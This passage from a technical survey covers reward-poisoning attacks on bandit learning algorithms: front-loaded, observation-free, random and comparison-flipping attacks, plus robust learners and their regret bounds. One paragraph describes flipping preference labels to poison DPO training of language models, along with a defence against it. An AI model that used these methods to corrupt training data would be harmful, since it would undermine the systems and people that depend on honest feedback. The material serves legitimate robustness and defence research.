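*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to linear Markov decision processes, in which an action affects the next situation as well as the current reward, and both depend linearly on features. The attacker now wants to impose a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The condition is again that some false reward parameters make the target policy best by a positive margin without changing the rewards that policy earns. When each episode has only one decision, the condition reduces to the one for linear bandits.

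Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run backwards instead of forwards. These tasks aren't linear, so the researchers first trained a model to find features that make them approximately linear. For each task, they collected 100 learned versions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. The attacker imposed its policy in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable versions and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. Different training runs on the same task produced different features and sometimes different classifications. The test therefore predicts whether the attack will succeed in a particular linear representation, and the researchers caution that the result may not hold for the original task.

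## Attacks defined by which rounds they strike

An attacker with a limited budget should use it when the learner is easiest to mislead. UCB settles on an estimate of an arm's reward within a few pulls, so an attacker should corrupt the earliest rewards. Robust Phased Elimination eliminates arms so conservatively at first that the same attack would use up the budget with little effect.

### Striking first

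Early changes do more harm because the learner's averages contain few rewards. With the two arms whose means are 0.9 and 0.4, and a minimum reward of 0, an attacker can bring the better arm's average below 0.4 after one genuine reward by changing its next two rewards to 0, for a total change of 1.8. After 1,000 genuine rewards, the attacker must change more than 1,250 rewards to 0, for a total change of about 1,125.

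The simplest front-loaded attack sets every reward to 0 until the budget, C, runs out. Bogunovic and colleagues use it to show that no learner can guarantee regret below order C. In their example, two arms have noiseless rewards of 1 and −1, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Each zero changes a reward by 1, so the attack lasts C rounds. The learner must pull one arm at least C/2 times during the attack. If that arm is the worse one, the learner loses 2 per pull, or at least C in total. Knowing C doesn't help, because the rewards in those rounds contain no information about which arm is better.

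An attacker who uses the budget, C, only on the best arm can hide it from the learner for longer. Suppose one of d arms has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and the attacker zeroes only the best arm's reward. All arms look the same until the learner has pulled the best one C times. After about Cd/2 rounds, at least half of the arms still have fewer than C pulls, and any of them could be the best, so the regret is of order Cd. With 50 arms and a budget of 150, the attack can hide the best arm for 3,750 rounds instead of 150.

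These bounds apply even to the best possible learner. UCB can lose far more, because the zeros stay in its averages after the attack ends. Suppose the attacker zeroes every reward in the first 20 rounds of the two-armed example, with σ = 0.1. The arms look identical, so UCB alternates between them and pulls each ten times. The attacker's changes total 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.4 = 13.

The two arms are exactly tied going into round 21, so the outcome depends on which one UCB pulls. If it pulls the worse arm, that arm's average rises above 0 and UCB keeps pulling it. The better arm still has an average of 0 from ten pulls, and its bonus of 0.3√(ln t/10) doesn't reach 0.4 until after round 50 million. If UCB pulls the better arm in round 21, it keeps pulling that one and the attack does no further harm. A program that always breaks ties in favour of the first arm in its list will therefore show the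 attack either succeeding completely or failing completely, depending on the order of the list.

*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* applies the flip-θ attack in the first k rounds and leaves all later rewards clean. The experiment has 20 arms with 20 features each. The arms get new random features in every round during the attack, and the features stay fixed afterwards. According to the paper, varied features help an unprotected learner learn the false parameter quickly. Once the features are fixed, the learner is likely to keep pulling the same bad arm, which makes it harder to find the true parameter.

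This design favours the attack, because a real attacker usually couldn't make the features stop varying at the right moment. When Bogunovic and colleagues let the features keep varying after a flip-θ attack with a budget of 50, regret had almost stopped growing by round 5,000, whereas with fixed features it was still growing linearly.

The paper labels its runs with a corruption level of 2k, up to 900, which overstates the corruption. It defines the level as the largest change to any available arm in each round, summed over rounds and, with this experiment's settings, divided by 1.5. For the features it describes, this is roughly 0.37 per round, so the run labelled 900, with k = 450, has a level of about 170. In the runs labelled 180 and above, the paper's robust learner for unknown C had much lower regret than the unprotected learners. Without an attack, it had higher regret than the standard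 linear learner it builds on.

### Planning an attack without seeing the pulls

An attacker who sets all rewards to 0 doesn't need to know which arms the learner pulls. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) studies attackers who never see the pulls. These attackers have less information than the weak attacker, who knows all past pulls.

Suppose this attacker wants UCB to settle on the worse arm in the two-armed example. Zeroing the better arm's rewards for the first 30 rounds and leaving the worse arm's rewards alone achieves little. UCB pulls the better arm only twice in those rounds, so that arm's bonus stays large. The learner returns to it at around round 115, receives a few genuine rewards and recovers.

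A two-stage plan works much better:

1. For the first 20 rounds, the attacker zeroes the rewards of both arms.
2. For the next 10 rounds, it zeroes only the better arm's rewards.

In the first stage, UCB pulls each arm ten times, as before. In the second stage, only the target can produce a reward above 0, so the result no longer depends on how UCB breaks the tie. UCB then stays with the target for more than 50 million rounds. Making the target look bad at first helps the attacker because UCB then collects many zeros from the better arm, and those pulls shrink that arm's bonus. Fake low ratings keep UCB away from a film for the same reason.

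The attack changes the rewards UCB receives by at most 13.9 in total. The total is 27 if the largest change prepared in each round counts, because the attacker has to prepare a change to the better arm in all 30 rounds. Both totals are much smaller than the damage. The attacker must know that the learner uses UCB, roughly how noisy the rewards are, and which arm is better. On a news site, someone who can switch off click recording for chosen articles could carry out this attack without learning which articles visitors saw. Clicks are noisier, with σ = 1/2, so both stages would have to be about 25 times as long.

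The plan also works on ε-greedy, but how long it works depends on the exploration schedule. After ten zeros, the better arm needs nine genuine rewards of 0.9 to bring its average above 0.4. Collecting them takes about 180 rounds if ε-greedy explores in a tenth of all rounds, but around two billion rounds if its exploration probability falls like 1/t.

### Waiting until the learner is ready to decide

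Bogunovic and colleagues attacked LinUCB, Thompson sampling and an unprotected elimination algorithm from the first round. They call this a poor strategy against Robust Phased Elimination, which requires overwhelming evidence to drop an arm in its early phases. When this algorithm doesn't know C, it assumes a corruption level for each phase and widens its elimination threshold accordingly. In their experiments, the assumed level in phase h is

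Ĉ_h = min(√T, T/2^h)

where h starts at 0. The attack begins in the first phase in which Ĉ_h is below the true budget C.

With T = 40,000 and C = 150, that is phase 9, which begins after at least 2,555 rounds. The table is derived from the reported settings, with five features per arm. The last column shows how much the attacker could change each reward on average if it used its whole budget in that phase.

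| Phase | Pulls in the phase (at least) | Assumed corruption level | Elimination threshold | Average change per pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 640 | 200 | 3.33 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1,280 | 156 | 1.47 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 2,560 | 78 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 39 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The best and worst arms in this experiment differ by only about 1.2. Up to phase 8, the algorithm would drop an arm only if it looked worse than it could plausibly be. In phase 9, the threshold for dropping an arm falls to 0.54 and a concentrated attack has a chance, but false rewards from earlier phases no longer count. An average change of 0.06 per pull is still far below the threshold, so the attacker should direct the budget at a few good arms, as the Top-N attack does.

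The starting phase comes from the regret proof, not from a search over starting times. Judging by the table, starting one phase later would work about as well, because the threshold and the average change both fall by roughly half. Bogunovic and colleagues used the same starting phase for the version of the algorithm that knows C.

Starting the attack at a different time for each learner is fairer than using a shared starting time. Attacking every learner from round 1 would make Robust Phased Elimination look safer than it is, while waiting until after round 2,555 would let LinUCB collect a large amount of clean data first.

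### Striking at random

Some attacks corrupt the rewards in randomly chosen rounds. *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan et al., 2020) studies an attacker who strikes each round with a fixed probability and can change the reward by any amount. Niss and Tewari (2020) study "ε-contamination", in which arbitrary values replace a small share of the rewards. Here η denotes that share because ε already denotes the margin.

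If an attacker can change rewards by any amount, corrupting a small fraction of them can shift an arm's average arbitrarily far. For example, if an arm has a mean of 0.9 and the attacker replaces 10% of its rewards with −1,000, the arm's average falls by about 100.

The median barely moves, because it depends on the order of the rewards and not on their size. If an attacker replaces a share η of an arm's rewards with extremely low values, the median falls to the point below which a fraction

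(1/2 − η)/(1 − η)

of the genuine rewards lie. For η = 0.1 this fraction is 0.444. If the genuine rewards follow a normal distribution with σ = 0.1, the median falls by only 0.014, however low the false values are. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest rewards and averages the rest. If it discards 10% at each end, it removes all the false values in this example along with the highest genuine ones, and falls by about 0.02.

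This protection has limits even when the attack is random. The shift of 0.014 doesn't shrink as more data arrive, so a learner that relies on medians can't reliably separate two arms that are closer than that. The median is nearly useless for clicks. Two articles with click rates of 10% and 6% both have a median of 0, and a trimmed mean that discards the top 10% of rewards also gives 0 for both.

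A strategic attacker concentrates its changes on particular rounds or arms. In the earlier estimate for the oracle attack with a margin of 0.3, UCB pulled the better arm only about eight times in 5,000 rounds. The attacker altered less than 0.2% of all rewards, but those included every reward from the better arm, so even the median of that arm's rewards was false. A learner can therefore withstand random changes to 10% of its rewards but fail when an attacker changes a much smaller fraction.

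Some contamination models also prevent the attacker from front-loading its changes. Bogunovic and colleagues discuss one by Kapoor, Patel and Kar (2019), in which at most a share η of the rewards so far may be false at any point in the run. With η = 0.05, the attacker can alter at most one of the first 20 rewards, so it couldn't set all 20 to zero as in the attack on UCB. An attacker limited only by a total budget can make all its changes in the rounds where they do the most damage.

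If no single change exceeds B, the total in the contamination model is at most B·η·T, and Bogunovic and colleagues' guarantees apply with C set to that value. But this C grows in proportion to T, so a regret bound of order C permits a constant loss per round. With B = 1, η = 0.05 and T = 40,000, C is 2,000, more than 13 times the budget of 150 in their experiment. Conversely, a single change of 1,000 would exceed the budget of 150 and void the guarantee, but it would barely change a median. Random attacks are a reasonable model of faulty sensors and damaged logs, but a learner that withstands them may still be easy for a strategic attacker to manipulate.

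### Flipping the results of comparisons

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms in each round and receives only the result of a comparison between them. A website might show a visitor two articles and record which one the visitor prefers. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, assume that each arm has a hidden reward that depends linearly on its features. In the most common version, arm a beats arm b with probability

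1/(1 + exp(r_b − r_a))

where r_a and r_b are the hidden rewards. Regret counts the shortfall of both arms in every round, so a good learner ends up comparing the best arm with itself.

The attacker sees which two arms the learner picked and which one won, then decides whether to flip the result. It can flip at most C results. In earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues (2021), the attacker had to alter results before the learner picked its pair. Strong and weak attackers in ordinary bandits differ in the same way. With two-arm comparisons, though, all flips are the same size, so the attacker decides only which results to flip.

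If two arms have hidden rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, the better one wins about 62 of every 100 comparisons. The table shows how many it appears to win under each attack and how many flips the attack requires.

| Attack | Flips per 100 comparisons | Apparent wins of the better arm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 62 |
| flip every result | 100 | 38 |
| flip each result with probability 0.3 | 30 | 55 |
| flip 30% of the better arm's wins | 19 | 44 |
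| make the target win every time | 62 | 0 |

The dueling version of the front-loaded flip-θ attack flips every result from the first round until the budget runs out. This exactly reverses the apparent difference between the arms, from 0.5 to −0.5, but it wastes 38 of every 100 flips by turning a win for the target into a loss. An attacker who flips only the better arm's wins avoids this waste and needs just over 12 flips per 100 comparisons to make the arms look equal.

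Random flips are the weakest of these attacks. With any flip probability below one-half, the better arm still wins more than half of its comparisons. In the table's example, the apparent difference in reward shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.2, which slows learning but doesn't change which arm looks better.

An attacker who makes the target win every comparison has to flip many results at first. If the attack works, the learner starts comparing the target with itself and the attacker no longer has to do anything, just as the oracle attack leaves rewards unchanged when the learner pulls the target. However, a perfect record could make the target look suspicious when genuine preferences are as mixed as 62 to 38.

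Di and colleagues' robust learner, RCDB, gives less weight to a comparison when it has little data on the difference in features between the two arms. Such comparisons are most common early on, when a front-loaded attack does its damage. The weights limit how much a flip in any round can add to the error in the learner's estimate. In simulations with several types of flips, RCDB did better than existing dueling learners.

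An attacker can also keep a dueling learner from identifying the best arm by replacing comparison results with coin tosses, much as an attacker uses zeros in an ordinary bandit. In Di and colleagues' example, one of d arms has a hidden reward of 1/4 and the others have 0. The attacker substitutes a coin toss whenever the learner compares the good arm with another, up to C times. Each round involves at most two arms, so the learner can fail to identify the good arm for about Cd/4 rounds, and regret is again of order Cd for any learner.

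In 2026, researchers applied similar ideas to training language models on human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of response pairs, each labelled with the response people preferred. The attacker has the whole dataset, so it chooses which labels to flip rather than when to strike. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the attacker, like its bandit counterpart, tries to impose a chosen behaviour with as few changes as possible. The paper proves that, for a simplified class of models, flipping a given label shifts the training gradient by the same amount whatever the model's current parameters. The attacker can therefore look for a small set of flips whose shifts add up to the one it needs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the same property for defence.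 Given an upper limit K on the number of flips, their method removes the K pairs whose labels would shift the gradient most if flipped. This resembles a trimmed mean, but it selects pairs by the damage they could do rather than by how unusual they look. It helps most when the attacker has concentrated on high-impact pairs, but it also discards genuine preferences, which can bias training even when nobody has flipped a label.

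## How robust learners resist, and what regret theory predicts

Most robust learners are ordinary bandit algorithms modified to allow for an attacker who has used the whole budget in the worst possible place. They require more evidence before they stop pulling an arm. This helps keep them from dropping the best arm, but it also makes them pull bad arms more often, even when nobody attacks.

### A bonus that allows for false rewards

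An attacker with a budget of C can lower the sum of an arm's rewards by at most C. After N pulls, the arm's average is therefore at most C/N too low. Lykouris and colleagues add this amount to the usual uncertainty about each arm, which becomes

√(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N

A simple robust learner pulls the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its average is lower than another arm's by more than the sum of their uncertainties, each of which includes an allowance for corruption. A robust version of UCB adds the same allowance, C/N_i, to its bonus, so arm i's score is μ̂_i + 3σ√(log t/N_i) + C/N_i.

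This example uses the two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.4, with σ = 0.1, a budget of C = 25 and rewards that can't go below 0. The table shows the most the attacker can do to the better arm, ignoring noise.

| Pulls of the better arm | Lowest possible average | Allowance 25/N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 28 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
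| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.025 | 0.90 |

The sum never falls below the true mean of 0.9. The learner therefore returns to the better arm as soon as the worse arm's score drops below 0.9, no matter how the attacker uses its budget of 25.

The worse arm gets the same allowance, which increases regret even without an attack. In 5,000 rounds, plain UCB needs about 3 pulls of the worse arm before that arm's score falls below 0.9. With the allowance it needs about 64, so regret without an attack rises from about 1.5 to 32. An attacker who spends the whole budget on raising the worse arm's rewards can increase this to about 119 pulls and a regret of about 60. By comparison, plain UCB had a regret of about 2,500 under an oracle attack with the same budget and a margin of 0.3.

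The extra regret hardly depends on the gap. The learner pulls an arm with a gap of Δ roughly C/Δ to 2C/Δ extra times, and each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the total is between C and 2C per arm. Lykouris and colleagues' theorem for this learner has a larger term, C/Δ per arm. Wang and colleagues tighten this to KC across all K arms and prove that the guarantee also holds against a strong attacker.

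The learner has to know the attacker's budget C or an upper bound on it. If it assumes a budget of 250 when the attacker has only 25, it pulls the worse arm about 540 times. The guarantee no longer applies if the learner assumes a smaller budget than the attacker has.

*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* uses the same idea. After k pulls of an arm, the learner draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/(k + 1) and a mean C̄/(k + 1) higher than usual, where C̄ is the attack budget it prepares for. If the attacker's actual budget C is unknown, the paper sets C̄ to √(T ln K/K). For two arms and 5,000 rounds this is about 42, enough to cover an attack budget of 25.

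### Thresholds that tighten from phase to phase

Elimination algorithms can't bring back a good arm they have wrongly eliminated, so the allowance for corruption matters even more for them. Robust Phased Elimination, the linear learner from Bogunovic and colleagues, restarts its estimate in every phase and widens its elimination threshold in proportion to the assumed budget. It also pulls every arm in its sample a minimum number of times. Without that minimum, an attacker could distort the average of a rarely pulled arm with little corruption.

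A learner that is given the attacker's budget C uses it in every phase and keeps the best arm with high probability. Without C, the learner assumes a budget that shrinks from phase to phase. This eventually falls below C, and the attacker can then make the learner eliminate the best arm.

The resulting loss is roughly C². The assumed budget multiplied by the phase length stays near T, so the first unsafe phase lasts about T/C rounds. An attacker who spends the whole budget there shifts averages by about C ÷ (T/C) = C²/T. The learner will therefore discard the best arm only if it keeps another within about C²/T of it, and over T rounds that gap adds up to about C².

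Over a million rounds, the learner loses about 0.01 per round when C = 100 and about 1 per round when C = 1,000. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a loss of 1 spans their entire range, and the guarantee becomes useless when C reaches √T.

### Less weight for unfamiliar directions

Phased elimination needs to pull the same arm many times, which is impossible when features change every round. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* and *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* instead enlarge LinUCB's bonus in proportion to C. But LinUCB's bonus shrinks only like 1/√N when the learner pulls one arm repeatedly, so the allowance for corruption is roughly C/√N instead of C/N. With C = 25, this allowance takes about 2,500 pulls to fall to 0.5, compared with 50 pulls at C/N. As a result, the regret bound is of order dC√T for d features, with C multiplying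 √T.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, solve this by changing the estimate itself. Their learner, CW-OFUL, gives each observation a weight of

w = min(1, α/√(xᵀA⁻¹x))

in the regression, where A now includes the weights of past observations. The square root is large when the learner has little data in the direction of x. A false reward would shift the estimate most in that case, and the weight limits the shift. In the measure that LinUCB uses for its confidence region, all the false rewards together can move the estimate by at most αC. He and colleagues choose α proportional to √d/C, so this limit is about as large as the error from ordinary noise. The bonus then no longer has to grow with C.

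Robustness slows learning at first. With five features, feature vectors of length 1, noise of σ = 1 and C = 25, the formulas give the first observation in a new direction a weight of only 0.13. A new observation counts fully only after about 100 pulls in that direction. This slower learning adds regret of order dC, the least any learner can achieve.

The weights depend on features and not on rewards, so the learner discounts rewards from unfamiliar directions equally, whether they are genuine or false. The linear version of robust Thompson sampling uses the same weights.

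### Random pulls and the order of moves

A learner can also dilute the attack by choosing at random which observations to use. Lykouris and colleagues run a fast and a slow elimination algorithm side by side, using the slow one with probability 1/C in each round. A weak attacker can't know which algorithm will receive a false reward, so the slow one receives total corruption of at most 1 on average. When the slow algorithm drops an arm, the fast one must drop it too. When C is unknown, they use about log T algorithms, each running half as often as the one before, so at least one is slow enough to be safe.

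BARBAR, a learner from Gupta and colleagues, never permanently eliminates an arm. It works in epochs and estimates each arm's gap using only data from the previous epoch. It then pulls each arm in proportion to 1/gap², in random order, so even an arm that looks poor gets some pulls and its estimate can recover.

Suppose an epoch has 1,000 rounds and BARBAR pulls a particular arm in 50 of them. If a weak attacker uses a budget of 25 on that arm, BARBAR pulls the arm in only about 5% of the corrupted rounds, so the false rewards add up to about 1.25 and shift the arm's average by 0.025. A strong attacker can use the whole budget on the 50 pulls and shift the average by 25/50 = 0.5. BARBAR's proof relies on this dilution of the weak attacker's budget, and it fails if the attacker sees the pull first.

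Lykouris and colleagues' learner has the same weakness. Once the attacker has made the fast algorithm drop the best arm, only the slow one still pulls it, so a strong attacker knows that every reward from this arm goes to the slow algorithm.

A weak attacker can also harm BARBAR through its epoch lengths, which depend on the rewards. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) points out that an attacker can manipulate these lengths to make BARBAR pull suboptimal arms more often. The paper's successor to BARBAR, called BARBAT, fixes the epoch lengths in advance.

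Strong attackers can exploit a different weakness in learners for adversarial bandits, such as Exp3. These learners estimate an arm's value by dividing its reward by the probability of pulling it, so that rare pulls count for more. If that probability is 0.01, a false change of 1 in the reward shifts the estimate by 100. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, replace the division with an estimate that limits the effect of any single reward, with a separate limit for each arm. When C is known, their learner has regret of order √(dT log K) + dC, even if an opponent also changes the true rewards from round to round. Without corruption, this matches the best known rate. Nobody yet has a computationally efficient method with the same guarantee for very large sets of arms.

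### Why trimming isn't enough

Trimmed means and medians protect against a few extreme rewards, but an attacker limited only by a budget C on the total change can spread that change across many rewards. If a learner has pulled an arm 50 times, an attacker with C = 25 can subtract 0.5 from every reward. The mean, the median and any trimmed mean all fall by exactly 0.5. An allowance of C/N, where N is the number of pulls, is also 0.5 here and so covers this attack.

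"Robust UCB" often refers to a 2013 algorithm designed for heavy-tailed rewards, meaning rewards with frequent extreme values, rather than poisoning. Lykouris and colleagues list it among the deterministic learners that an adaptive attacker can defeat. A learner may face both poisoning and heavy-tailed noise, and *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) combines protection against the two.

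### Predicted regret

The table gives the growth rates of the main bounds, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Attacker | C known | C unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination, Wang and colleagues | strong | sum of (log T)/Δ_i, plus KC | √(KT) + KC² |
| Robust Thompson sampling | strong | √(KT) + KC | √(KT) for C up to about √(T/K), then no guarantee |
| Robust Phased Elimination, Bogunovic and colleagues | strong | √(dT log K) + d^(3/2)·C | the same plus C², for C well below √T |
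| CW-OFUL, He and colleagues | strong | d√T + dC | d√T for C up to √T, then no guarantee |
| BARBAR, Gupta and colleagues | weak | not required | sum of (log² T)/Δ_i, plus KC |

When the learner knows the attack budget C, regret should grow linearly with C. When it doesn't, theory predicts that regret will either grow as C² or stay flat up to a threshold, above which performance may collapse. The lack of a guarantee above the threshold means that some attack succeeds on some problem, though other attacks may fail.

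These bounds describe growth and rarely say anything about the size of regret in a particular simulation. Bogunovic and colleagues' theorem for unknown C covers budgets up to

√T/(4d(log log d + 18) log T)

With the five features and 40,000 rounds used in their experiments, that is about 0.05, while the attacker had a budget of 150. BARBAR's constants are also large. With two arms, δ = 0.05 and T = 5,000, its first epoch would last about 17,000 rounds, so it would pull arms at random for the whole run. Researchers who test these algorithms usually have to choose smaller constants, and the theorems don't cover the resulting versions.

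Some regret bounds for "best-of-both-worlds" learners have a term in √C instead of C. These learners aim for logarithmic regret when rewards are stochastic and √T regret when they are adversarial. Regret measured from the clean means must be at least of order C in the worst case, so a √C bound can hold for large C only if regret is measured from the poisoned rewards. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) shows that the √C term can also have a large multiplier. In an example with two arms and a gap of Δ, regret is at least 1/16 of the smaller of √T and √(C/Δ), even though the corruption never changes which arm is best.

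### Low regret without an attack limits robustness

A learner that doesn't know the attacker's budget C can't have both very low regret without an attack and strong protection against one. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if the learner's regret bound without an attack, R₀, is at most T/16, then a strong attacker with a budget of C = 2R₀ causes linear regret in some bandit problem.

Two situations that look the same to the learner show where the factor of 2 comes from:

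1. Arm A has a mean of 0.5 and arm B a mean of 0.25, and nobody attacks. If R₀ = 100, the learner can pull B at most 400 times, because each pull costs 0.25.
2. Arm A still has a mean of 0.5, but B's mean is now 0.75. The attacker subtracts 0.5 whenever the learner pulls B, so B again appears to have a mean of 0.25.

The learner receives the same rewards in both situations, so it again pulls B at most 400 times. The attacker changes rewards by at most 400 × 0.5 = 200 in total, which is 2R₀. Over 40,000 rounds the learner loses at least 0.25 × 39,600 = 9,900, and the loss grows with T.

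A weak attacker facing a learner that pulls at random would have to lower B's reward in all 40,000 rounds, for a total corruption of 20,000. This explains the gap Wang and colleagues find between weak and strong attackers. When the learner does not know C, a strong attacker needs a budget of order √T at most to cause linear regret in a learner with the best worst-case rate, while a weak attacker needs a budget of order T against the best defences. No learner can guarantee a bound like BARBAR's, which is logarithmic in T plus a multiple of C, against a strong attacker.

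When the learner knows C, the best regret bounds add KC for a strong attacker but only C for a weak one. This is because a strong attacker can hide the best arm for about KC/2 rounds by acting only when the learner pulls it, whereas a weak attacker would have to act in every round.

Learners can accept higher regret in exchange for more protection. He and colleagues let the user choose the budget C̄ that CW-OFUL protects against, which adds regret of order dC̄ even if no attack comes. They also extend the lower bound to d features, where a budget of order R₀/d is enough to cause linear regret. Wang and colleagues get a similar trade-off by running several learners with different assumed budgets and selecting among them. One version has regret of order √(KC)·T^(2/3). For a fixed number of arms, this is lower than KC² once C exceeds about T^(4/9), which is 464 for a million rounds.

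*Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* also selects among assumed budgets. It restarts LinUCB at regular intervals and uses Exp3 to choose the assumed budget for the next interval. The paper claims regret of order √d·(C + 1)·T^(3/4), plus a smaller term. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* calls the proof in a 2021 version of that paper flawed, because the proof relies on a result for learners whose assumed budget stays fixed, while this learner's assumed budget can change between intervals.

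One way to avoid the lower bound is to assume that the features vary a lot. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that a greedy linear learner, which never explores deliberately, then has regret of order (√(dT) + C log T)/λ₀ without knowing C, where λ₀ measures how much the features vary. The learner gets information about every direction whichever arm it pulls, so the attacker can't keep it from the evidence it needs. But if the features never vary in some direction, λ₀ is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing.

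### Why attack and defence theorems don't conflict

Liu and Shroff concluded from their ACE attack that no learner for stochastic bandits can be both "robust and good" when an attacker poisons its rewards round by round, which seems to contradict every guarantee in the table. They attributed the difference from Lykouris and colleagues' and Gupta and colleagues' results to the order of moves, since their attacker sees each pull before poisoning the reward. The order of moves can't be the whole explanation, because later learners have guarantees against this kind of attacker.

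The attack budget explains the rest. A robust learner's guarantee holds against an attacker who changes rewards by at most C in total. ACE has no such limit, and the total it needs grows like log T. Against the robust version of UCB that allows for C = 25, an oracle attack with a margin of 0.3 and no budget limit still succeeds over 5,000 rounds, but by the simple formula it now needs a total change of about 92 instead of 7. If rewards have no floor, Zuo's strategy of one large early subtraction needs less. Keeping plain UCB away from the better arm takes a change of about 1.4, and keeping the robust version away takes about 26.4, just above the 25 it allows for.

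The same holds as T grows. For any fixed C, the robust learner's loss per round shrinks towards zero, but ACE's total corruption eventually exceeds C. A learner could instead allow for corruption that grows with T, say up to c·log T for a constant c. Its regret would still be of order log T, so ACE would still defeat it, but only with more than c·log T of corruption. The two theorems are consistent because in one of them the attacker may choose its budget after the learner has fixed its allowance.

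A learner designed to tolerate total reward corruption of order √T withstands every attack whose total corruption is of order log T, once T is large enough. Its regret without an attack is then also of order √T, so it isn't "good" in the sense of Liu and Shroff's theorem, which requires regret of order log T. Elsewhere in the paper, they call any learner with sublinear regret good. Under that broader definition, good learners can withstand attacks with logarithmic total corruption, and the corruption an attacker needs grows with the learner's regret.

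## What published comparisons found

The regret bounds for robust learners have constants too large to be informative about runs of 5,000 or 40,000 rounds, so evidence about such runs must come from simulations in which robust and ordinary learners face the same attacks. The robust learners usually had lower regret. But several of these tests used attack budgets that the theorems don't cover or algorithms other than the ones with proofs, and in some, ordinary learners recovered without any protection.

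### Similar averages, different worst runs

Bogunovic and colleagues compared Robust Phased Elimination with LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling and a non-robust elimination algorithm. They used the 50-arm problems described above, with 40,000 rounds, a budget of 150 and either the flip-θ or Top-N attack. The robust learner ran without the budget as an input. Over ten runs, all the learners ended with similar average regret, but LinUCB and Thompson sampling varied far more from run to run. In each learner's two worst runs, regret grew visibly linearly for LinUCB and Thompson sampling but flattened out by the end for the robust learner.

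A rough calculation shows how the averages can be so close. With the test's settings, Robust Phased Elimination can't drop any arm until about round 5,100, and it loses about 0.6 per round until then, so its regret is roughly 3,000 in every run, with or without an attack. LinUCB loses little when the attack fails, but it loses about 24,000 if it gets stuck on an arm that is 0.6 worse than the best. If that happened in one run in eight, its average regret would also be about 3,000. The robust learner therefore avoids a small chance of a very large loss by accepting a moderate loss in every run.

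Ten runs are too few to establish that the robust learner avoids such failures. A learner that fails in 10% of runs would complete ten runs without failing about 35% of the time. Bogunovic and colleagues repeated the test with 40 runs, looked at the four worst for each learner and found much the same pattern. The repeat is much better evidence than the original test, because a learner with that failure rate would complete 40 runs without failing only 1.5% of the time.

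### Varied features help ordinary learners recover

Ordinary learners did much better when the arms' features varied from round to round than in the 50-arm test, where the features never changed. Bogunovic and colleagues attacked LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling and the greedy linear learner on problems with 25 arms and 5,000 rounds, in which each arm's features varied randomly around a fixed centre. They ran ten trials with budgets of 50 and 150.

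With enough variation in the features, the regret of all three learners grew roughly in proportion to the attacker's budget. Bogunovic and colleagues have a theorem that predicts this for the greedy learner, but not for the other two. They also tested the greedy learner with different amounts of feature variation at a budget of 150. Its regret was highest and least predictable when the features didn't vary at all, and above a certain level, more variation made little difference.

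Bogunovic and colleagues also tested attacks using film ratings from MovieLens. In each of ten runs, they picked one user at random and offered the learner 30 randomly chosen films per round for 20,000 rounds. All three ordinary learners again recovered from attacks with a budget of 150, but the researchers caution that a stronger attack might still cause linear regret.

*Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* also used MovieLens, but there the ordinary learners did worse. It compared the same three learners with its own robust learner in ten runs of a million rounds each, with 20 arms, ten features and a budget of 100. The robust learner had lower regret than all three, both when the attacker replaced rewards with noise and under the oracle attack. The paper reports the same ranking for Netflix ratings and simulated data.

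The choice of films may explain the different results. The paper drew 20 films for each run and apparently kept them throughout, so a learner that had settled on a bad film received little new evidence about the others. In Bogunovic and colleagues' test, the selection changed every round. The two papers also used different versions of the attacks, which may have contributed to the difference.

Fixed features can hurt a greedy learner even without an attack. In the experiment in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, features are fixed when there is no attack. In that setting, the greedy learner had so much more regret than the other four learners that the plot omits it.

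### Algorithms that differ from the ones with proofs

Bogunovic and colleagues tested a version of Robust Phased Elimination with different constants from the one in their theorems. They had chosen the original constants to make the analysis convenient and found that others worked better in practice. When the learner knows C, the tested version's allowance for corruption is about 2,000 times smaller than the theorem's. With the theorem's allowance and a budget of 150, the elimination threshold would stay above 17 for all 40,000 rounds. The best and worst arms differ by only 1.2, so the algorithm would never drop an arm.

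With the smaller allowance, the learner behaved much the same under attack whether or not it knew C. Without an attack, it had considerably lower regret if it knew that C was 0, because it could drop arms much sooner. These results support the algorithm's design, with its fresh estimates and tightening thresholds, but don't test the theorem.

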